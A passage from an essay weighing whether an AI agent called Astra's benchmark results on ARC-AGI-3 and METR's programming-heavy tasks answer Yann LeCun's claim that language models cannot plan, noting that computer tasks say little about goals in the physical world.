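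Even a complete record of an agent's actions wouldn't show how it chose them. An agent that runs a command, reads the error and tries another is searching by trial and error, without needing to predict anything. This works on a computer, where mistakes usually do little harm, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the mistake. Astra's low action counts suggest that it predicted the results of many moves instead of trying them. They don't show whether it compared several plans or produced a good one straight away.

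LeCun would probably reply that text and code are the easy case. According to Dina's paraphrase, he told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that language models handle sequences of symbols well. He has also conceded that predicting the next word works for programming, and METR's tasks are mostly programming. The ARC-AGI-3 games also suit a language model in one respect, because OpenAI's software turns each cell of the grid into about one token. He could add that a model with tools and a program around it is no longer a "pure LLM", though this objection is weaker against Astra's 62.7%, because the Standard harness only passed on Astra's notes.

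Some evidence supports his reply. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar growth in these areas but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. However, LeCun's 2022 passage makes no exception for code or for text, which language models work with. In his reply, he is therefore defending a narrower claim about goals in the physical world, and agents that work at a computer provide little evidence about that claim.
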